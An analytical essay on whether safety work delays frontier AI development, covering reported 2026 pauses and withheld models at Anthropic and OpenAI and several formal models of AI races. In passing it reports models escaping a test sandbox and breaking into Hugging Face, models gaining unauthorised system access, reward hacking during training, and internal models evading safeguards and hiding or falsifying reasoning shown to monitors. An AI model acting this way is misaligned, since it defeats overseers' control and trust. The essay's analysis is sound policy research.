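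When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. That is twice the figure Leike gave three months earlier, which fits his warning, although the two figures may not cover the same work.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, down from several months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

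A shorter testing period could reflect faster testing, less testing, or both. If a program runs in a day the same tests that used to take people a month, safety testing really does cause less delay. If the company has dropped the tests that need a month, it has saved time only by testing less. Problems discovered after testing can distinguish these cases, but the length of the testing period can't.

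### Models withheld from the public in 2026

The best-known model withheld for safety is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic had finished training it by late March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to launch new ‘Claude Mythos’ model with advanced reasoning features* (2026). In April the company offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, so they could improve their defences. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with additional safeguards, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this was less than three months after the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

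The public therefore waited about 11 weeks after Mythos Preview was finished, but safety may not explain all of the wait. Fable 5 was newer and cost less than half as much to use. In Mythos Preview's system card, the report on its abilities and safety, Anthropic attributed its decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills and described the model as the best-aligned it had trained. Anthropic was mainly guarding against misuse of a finished model, so the wait is poor evidence of how long alignment takes.

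To release Fable 5 quickly, Anthropic accepted lower performance on some requests by making the safeguards broader than it would have liked. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that the safeguards flag as cybersecurity-related, as well as most requests about biology and chemistry. The switch to the older model affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist who wanted Fable 5's help would have had to keep waiting or join a special access programme.

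Companies also keep some models internal for ordinary reasons. Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in August, but told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for programming and generating data. Even if Anthropic never releases Model 2, that need not delay its next model.

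Governments can also interrupt access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a US Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models over unspecified national security concerns. Customers lost access because of the order, not because alignment work had taken longer.

### Pauses in training

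Some delays in 2026 did affect development. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

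OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Meanwhile, it had concluded that Astra might have reached the level of cybersecurity ability that its safety policy calls "Critical". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy had committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI delayed Astra's release and parts of its development by several weeks. It gave no original schedule, so we can't calculate how late Astra was.

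Anthropic had stated in August that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of that month, describes several interruptions:

- In February the company undid three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly.
- In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them.
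- After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

Only part of the work in April was for alignment. Some of the faulty environments contained broken tasks, which even a company careless about safety would want to fix because they waste training. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This slowed development, but it delayed products more directly than it delayed the next model.

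The clearest delay to a whole model came when Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

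Amodei said he might extend the delay if security and alignment hadn't improved enough by January. The delay is more informative than a pause of fixed length because how long it lasts will depend partly on how hard the work turns out to be. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had made a similar point about OpenAI's pause, arguing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that companies should give themselves however much time they need to meet reasonable safety standards.

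### Slower use inside the company

Anthropic delayed wide staff use of Mythos Preview for 24 hours of testing, a delay it had not imposed on earlier models. A team ran about a dozen sets of tests at once, which included replaying a week of real programming requests and checking whether the model would try to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). The team found no sign of coherent harmful goals, and staff started using the model on 24 February.

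The 24 hours of testing were not enough to find the worst behaviour, which appeared only after staff had started using the model. Anthropic explained that the most serious problems are rare and tend to occur in long tasks, which the tests did not imitate well. The team had also concentrated on the most obvious failures because it had so little time. The delay was only a day because Anthropic chose to test for that long, and a thorough test would have taken longer.

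Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that, by the end of November, Anthropic had introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. This may delay the next model by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the old one. If the new model would have made them 20% faster, they lose 2.8 days of work at the old pace, which they can make up in about 2.3 days once they have the new model. If it would have made them three times as fast, they need more than nine days to catch up. The same wait therefore causes a longer delay as AI does more of the research.

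### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, used to include a commitment that could have caused a much longer delay. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

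Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for the most capable models. For example, the research organisation RAND reported that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

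Anthropic had difficulty with thresholds partly because better evidence takes a long time to gather. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that waited for each study before training its next model would be seriously delayed even if every result were reassuring.

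Competition was another reason. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that, according to the new policy, the least careful developers would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

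Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with public but non-binding safety goals, regular reports on risk, and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It said it had met the previous level's safeguard requirements on its own and at reasonable cost. It was worried about future requirements it might never be able to meet, in which case the pause would have had no end. The change therefore isn't evidence that alignment had already become very slow.

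Anthropic still paused later in 2026, after dropping the promise. But it can now decide how long each delay should last and take its competitors into account. Christiano's forecasts of delay were about this kind of choice.

### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. They said reinforcement learning had made the models better at getting round safeguards to earn rewards, and that some of them hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

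Some thought researchers could fix this, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. It also said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

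The sources were anonymous, and we don't know how many of their colleagues agree. But if they are right, the situation they describe is much closer to Yudkowsky's concern than the delay to Mythos Preview was. The companies would have powerful models but no aligned versions of them yet, so the delay he predicted would already have begun, and nobody could say how long it would last.

Keeping such models internal would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it wouldn't give the companies more time to align the next model. If they kept using the unreleased models to build stronger ones, capability would advance while alignment fell further behind. The public would see a long delay, even though the most dangerous part of the work had not slowed.

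### What would test the 50% estimate

The interruptions at Anthropic give a rough upper estimate of how much the company slowed its own development in 2026. The table counts "several weeks" as four and assumes that each interruption stopped all progress.

| Interruption | Days |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview training undone | 3 |
| Check before internal use | 1 |
| Freeze on changes to training environments | 30 |
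| Pause in higher-risk environments | 28 |
| Postponed pretraining | 42 |
| Total | 104 |

Losing 104 days in a year leaves 261 days of progress, so the delay would be 40% of that time. Yudkowsky's rule would require a delay of about 131 days. The real delay was probably far less than 104 days, because researchers can do other work when one kind is interrupted. But the 104 days don't include the ordinary alignment training that every model gets, and Anthropic may postpone pretraining again.

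The delays so far neither confirm nor refute Yudkowsky's proposition, and even an exact total wouldn't settle the question, because it would measure the delay a company chose to accept. If a company needs a year to align its AI but stops after six weeks, the measured delay is six weeks. The total also covers one year at a company that hasn't yet built an aligned AGI, whereas the proposition is about the whole path to one.

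Comparing two companies wouldn't help much either. Differences in computing power alone can put leading developers several months apart, and a company that takes less care with safety may also have different ideas. Each company's own records would be a better source. For every model, the company could publish when the model reached a given capability, when the company had enough evidence of alignment to use the model freely, and when it estimates it would have finished without the safety work. Outsiders would then have to check whether the evidence of alignment held up during later use.

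The trend over several generations of models would be particularly informative. Suppose a company takes ten months to build each model, and alignment adds one month for the first, two for the second and five for the third. The delay would have reached 50%, and there would be good reason to expect it to keep growing. If the delay instead stayed at one month while the models became much more capable, and serious problems did not keep appearing after release, Yudkowsky's estimate would look too high.

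The strongest evidence against his proposition would be an AGI that a careful company aligned with only a few extra weeks of work, and that kept behaving well when it had a real opportunity to take power. Good behaviour in tests would be much weaker evidence. His proposition would be best supported if a company built a very capable AI, worked hard to align it for more than half the time it took to build, and still couldn't trust it. If the people who spoke to Mills are right, Anthropic and OpenAI may find out within a year or so whether they are in that position.

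## Which cost decides the outcome when developers compete

Depending on the race, a developer can be at a disadvantage because it is late or because it is inefficient. Kokotajlo illustrated this in 2020 with three imagined futures, which he did not consider the most likely.

In one scenario, called FOOM, an AI system reaches a level of ability at which it rapidly becomes much better and cheaper, all within one laboratory, and whoever benefits gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The outcome then depends mostly on timing. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.

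In Gradual Economic Takeover, growth speeds up over several decades and billions of AGI agents come to dominate the economy, but nobody holds most of the power. The values of the most successful AI designs shape the future. These designs have the best combination of performance and cost, and arriving late hardly affects which ones succeed.

Final Conflict takes place in a similar economy, but several powerful factions spend almost a decade fighting for control, mostly through propaganda and shifting alliances. A poorer faction with a better strategy can beat a richer one, so leaders need the most capable AI advisers and care much less about their cost.

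The two hypothetical projects used earlier to compare Christiano's standard with MIRI's do very differently in these futures.

| Future | Late project (two years late, 1% overhead) | Limited project (on time, half as effective) |
|---|---|---|
| FOOM | Loses, unless it started more than two years ahead | Can win, if its AI is good enough to start the rapid improvement |
| Gradual Economic Takeover | Does well | Loses its customers |
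| Final Conflict | Lacks good advisers for two years, then has nearly the best | Gives its leaders poor advice throughout |

FOOM therefore supports the safe-lead view, and the gradual future supports the low-tax thesis. In Final Conflict, lost capability is also a disadvantage, but running costs matter less, because a government at risk of losing everything would gladly pay three times as much for better advice. A developer who has ruled out the best design is in more trouble there than one with high running costs, since extra spending may not make up for a worse design.

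Kokotajlo used the futures to compare alignment proposals. He thought Christiano's IDA would do well enough in FOOM despite its weaknesses, because it would be capable enough to start the rapid improvement. The first project to get that far could attract enormous investment to cover the overhead, perhaps by being nationalised. Another proposal, impact regularisation, trains an AI to avoid having large effects on the world. Such an AI might sell well in a gradual future but would make a poor adviser to a world leader, who needs to have large effects.

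He didn't think the gradual future was safe either. Given enough time, intense competition on cost and performance might remove everything people value that isn't profitable, such as art and leisure. Very intense competition to be first leaves too little time for alignment. He tentatively hoped for something in between, a moderate race to be first.

### A race in which safety costs points

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, described a race of the FOOM kind mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and *µ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is

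*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

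For example, suppose that *µ* is 2, enmity is 1, and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.4, the gap between them, and scores 1.1. The weaker team could match that score only by taking no precautions at all, which would make a disaster certain, so it has no reason to try. The stronger team wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

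If enmity is only 0.5, the stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.8, the gap divided by the enmity. Its rival could win by reducing its own safety to just under 0.4. But the rival values the stronger team's success half as much as its own, so a 40% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than an 80% chance of the stronger team's. Halving the enmity therefore reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

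Disaster is also less likely when teams know less. If enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team still wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both choose full safety. The chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the model might draw, is as follows.

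| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by reducing its safety, and the two strongest teams are usually closer in capability. But when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

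The model also supports reducing the alignment tax. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) takes a higher *µ* to mean that firms probably have to give up a smaller proportion of their score to reach a given level of safety. Halving the points a team gives up for full safety would have the same effect as doubling *µ*. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and know everything about each other, raising *µ* from 1 to 2 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

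The model treats every cost of safety as a single quantity. A team loses the same points whether it spends two months on tests, accepts a less efficient training method or gives up its favourite architecture. Only the order in which teams finish counts, so a performance loss matters only if it makes a team late. We therefore can't use the model to decide whether a team should prefer to be late or inefficient.

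### Do later models separate the costs?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the subtraction but added luck. Their model has a parameter for how decisive a small lead is. A team 0.4 points ahead wins about 60% of the time when the parameter is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 10. They found that public information about capabilities is usually safer than private information, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. Public information is more dangerous only in very decisive races. Part of the 2013 warning about information therefore depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins.

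Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, separated the computing power that developers spend on performance from what they spend on safety. If *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the two amounts, then

performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*,

safety = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × performance^(−*θ*).

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, and *θ* is the safety tax. When *θ* is high, better performance makes safety much harder to achieve.

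Christiano's shrinking-share test has an exact counterpart in this model. To keep safety constant, a developer must increase *X*ₛ in proportion to *X*ₚ^(*θβ*/*α*). Suppose *α* equals *β* and *X*ₚ grows a hundredfold. If *θ* is 0.5, the developer needs only ten times as much compute for safety, so safety's share falls. If *θ* is 1.5, the developer needs a thousand times as much, and the share rises.

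Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, the threshold above which the share also rises. So a tax on computer chips would help if alignment methods fail Christiano's test and do harm if they pass it. The model also partly supports the safe-lead view. If a subsidy makes one developer's compute cheap enough, its rivals can't keep up, and it can concentrate on safety until the chance of disaster is almost zero. A smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous. But compute is the only resource developers in this model use for safety, so the model has no separate time cost.

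*To regulate or not* (2019) treats money and time as separate costs. In its model, safe developers pay an extra cost and also work more slowly than unsafe ones. If an AI takes 60 steps to build and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, they finish in 40 rounds while the safe ones need 60. An investor can cover the extra cost, but the safe developers will still finish 20 rounds later.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, separates time costs from performance costs most clearly. In its model, two rival states choose in each period whether to wait until they understand a new technology better, use its most capable version, or use a weaker version that they understand better. Waiting imposes a time cost, and using the weaker version imposes a performance cost. Using the weaker version also resembles following MIRI's rule against designs that developers can't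 explain.

According to one of the paper's results, a partial safety improvement can be worse than none, which complicates the case for a low tax. Suppose a state can use a weak version with a 2% chance of disaster or a strong version with a 20% chance, and it chooses the weak one. If researchers then reduce the strong version's risk to 10%, the state may switch to it, raising the danger from 2% to 10%. Further improvements would eventually make everyone safer.

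The paper also concludes that a trailing state will cut corners if it is very hostile to the leader and still capable enough to have a chance. If it is less hostile or much weaker, it won't use the risky technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found some support for this among people playing a simplified race. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

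*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies and treats the date of arrival separately from spending on safety. Arriving late reduces a company's chance of winning the commercial prize but doesn't remove it. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, and by the same formula one a year behind them wins about 17%. The penalty for delay is far less severe than in FOOM, where a 100-day delay is fatal.

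None of these models includes a design restriction whose cost grows over time, although that may be the largest cost in the long run. Because most of their numbers are illustrative, the models are most useful for working out which assumptions make a given cost matter.

### Selling AI and using it for alignment research

A company can be in two of these races at once. Leike's warning in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* about a 10% performance tax applies to companies selling language models, whose customers can easily switch to a competitor.

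Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be acceptable for AI that does alignment research. Such an AI doesn't have to win customers, and since everyone benefits from alignment, he thought laboratories should share their progress freely. If the alignment research for each new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget without the tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%.

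The amount of work matters a great deal. If the work would cost 1% as much as developing the model before any tax, making it a hundred times as expensive would double the cost of development. If it would cost 0.1%, the same increase would bring it to only 10%. Leike added that the calculation fails if each generation of AI has a much higher performance tax than the last, because the taxes then compound.

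He also considered that researchers might need to find only one solution, which would keep working however capable AI became. The outcome would then depend on whether people could raise enough money to find it in time. If the search would cost $2 billion without a tax and $200 billion with one, and governments would pay $300 billion, the tax wastes a lot of money but doesn't change the outcome. Yudkowsky could consider a 20-to-1 slowdown for a similar reason.

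Delay still matters for alignment research. Leike warned that if alignment falls behind capabilities, developers will have to slow down or pause, which would be very hard to coordinate. A performance tax can also cause delay when computers are scarce. Suppose a project would take 1% of a company's computers for a month without the tax. With a tenfold slowdown, the company would need 10% of its computers to finish in a month. If it can spare only 1%, the project takes ten months. Leike's argument works best for a company willing to take computers away from its paying customers.

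### Recurrence, copying and checking

How much a cost matters also depends on how often developers incur it, whether their rivals have to incur it too, and whether anyone can tell who has incurred it.

| Cost | When it recurs | Can a follower avoid it by copying? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | When old methods stop working | Mostly, once someone publishes the method | Release dates, but not progress inside the company |
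| Performance | With every answer | No | The overhead, if they can test the model |
| Design restriction | For as long as the better design is forbidden | Only if someone publishes a safe substitute | The architecture and training records, if they have access |
| Development | Whenever developers need new data, tests or methods | Mostly | Spending, which doesn't prove that the work was useful |

A small recurring cost can exceed a large one-off cost. If a company spends $10 billion a year running its models, a 1% overhead costs $100 million a year, so in three years it costs as much as a one-off $300 million alignment project. Leike thought most development costs did not depend on the size of the model, so their share of the budget should fall as models grow. But if developers need a new method for each generation of models, they will keep paying for new research.

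Delays also accumulate if they hold up work on the next model, not just the release of the current one. A company that loses a month on every model is six months behind after six models.

Copying matters most for the safe-lead view. Suppose a leader builds its AI six months before a follower does, spends five months inventing a way to align it, and then publishes the method. The follower can apply the method in one month, so it finishes two months after the leader. If the leader had kept the method secret, the follower would have had to either spend five months inventing its own, finishing six months after the leader, or release an unaligned system. Publishing therefore shortens the leader's lead by four months but makes it much more likely that the follower's AI will be aligned.

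Yudkowsky thought that publishing discoveries that make AI more capable would reduce the lead to about three months, leaving too little time for alignment. Gan reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, if every company publishes every such discovery immediately, nobody can get ahead, so companies slow down as much as they would have under a joint agreement.

The two conclusions depend on different assumptions about rivals. Gan assumes that all the companies want to avoid a catastrophe and would go slowly if they had nothing to gain from hurrying. Yudkowsky worried about a careless project that would use the published work and carry on. Gan also notes that real publications come late, leave things out and reach foreign competitors, any of which would weaken his result.

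A leader could also share technical knowledge with a follower that agrees not to pursue a different, dangerous technology, a pact described in *The IAEA Solution*. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between the two developers. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, the leader has a reason to share as long as the rivals aren't too close.

Rivals are more likely to keep to an agreement if cheating is easy to detect. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds to the model of safe and unsafe developers a chance that people discover an unsafe developer's carelessness and refuse to buy its products. In each round, developers share the market in proportion to their speed. Suppose the market is worth 100 and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer earns 60. If it were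 also safe, it would earn 50, minus perhaps 5 for precautions, which leaves 45. An unsafe developer can therefore expect to earn less in that round than a safe one if the chance of discovery is above 25%, since 75% of 60 is 45.

Even 25% is harder to reach for some costs than for others. A regulator with access to a model can measure how much computing power its safety monitor uses, but it would have to inspect a company's computers continuously to know that the company had stopped training for a month. A company can prove that it spent $100 million on alignment without showing that its AI is any safer.

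### Can rules make everyone pay the same?

If every developer bears the same alignment tax, none falls behind the others because of it. A partial test of this idea is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to have internal safety controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

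The accord might equalise the cost of audits among the companies that signed it, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan calculated what could happen if audits made three competing companies use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies didn't also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra computing power from their customers. If a common rule also set their speed, the chance would be about 4%.

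These figures describe an invented scenario that assumes a very high initial risk. But they illustrate a general problem: when a rule equalises only one cost, developers can compete harder on whatever it leaves free. A company that slows down alone doesn't achieve much either. When one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. Risk then falls 27% as much as it would if the same limit applied to everyone.

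Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, made a stricter proposal in August 2026. Its *How to pace the US frontier* considers ways to control when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. In one version, which Gan summarises, outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government sets a maximum. In its worked example, the group guessed that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

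A limit on risk can still delay some companies more than others. If one company needs two months of alignment work to get below the limit and another needs six, the first gains four months on the second. That may be a good thing, because it gives companies a commercial reason to find faster ways to align AI. But companies still compete on speed once they are below the limit. If the limit is 5%, a company that spends another three months reducing its risk from 4% to 1% loses those months to a rival that stops at 4%.

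A fixed date would equalise the time cost better. If no company may train a more powerful model before October, a careful company that needs until September loses nothing by taking that long. But the date doesn't equalise running costs. If the careful company's model is 10% more expensive to use, customers can still leave in November, unless the rule also requires its rivals to adopt the same precautions.

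Neither rule would bind developers in other countries. If Chinese companies are seven months behind, as Epoch AI's average suggests, an American rule that delayed development by six months would cut the lead to one month, and a nine-month delay would eliminate it. Astral Codex Ten is less worried about this, partly because it assumes a longer American lead and partly because it thinks China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. If it is right about China's leaders, China is competing mainly on cost and performance, and an American delay would matter less than an American ban on an efficient design.

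In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a think tank, recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* goes further. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Semafor reports that it asks the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. In 2020 Kokotajlo hoped that the race over timing would turn out to be moderate, and he now wants governments to moderate it.

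The plan would also force companies to be more transparent and would spread power across more companies and countries. In the 2013 model, both changes usually increase the danger, although Emery-Xu and colleagues would disagree about transparency. In Gan's calculations, adding competitors also raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. These results assume that a developer can gain by going faster, so the order in which governments make the changes matters. Extra competitors are much less dangerous once a limit on speed is working.

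At present, governments would struggle to enforce such a limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or self-improvement. The framework leaves a government body to develop them later, together with the companies it will be measuring. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish its own framework for vetting new models. A company can't confirm that its rivals are bearing an alignment tax if it doesn't know what the rules require of them. Gan notes that a company that secretly goes faster improves its chance of winning even when everyone else complies.
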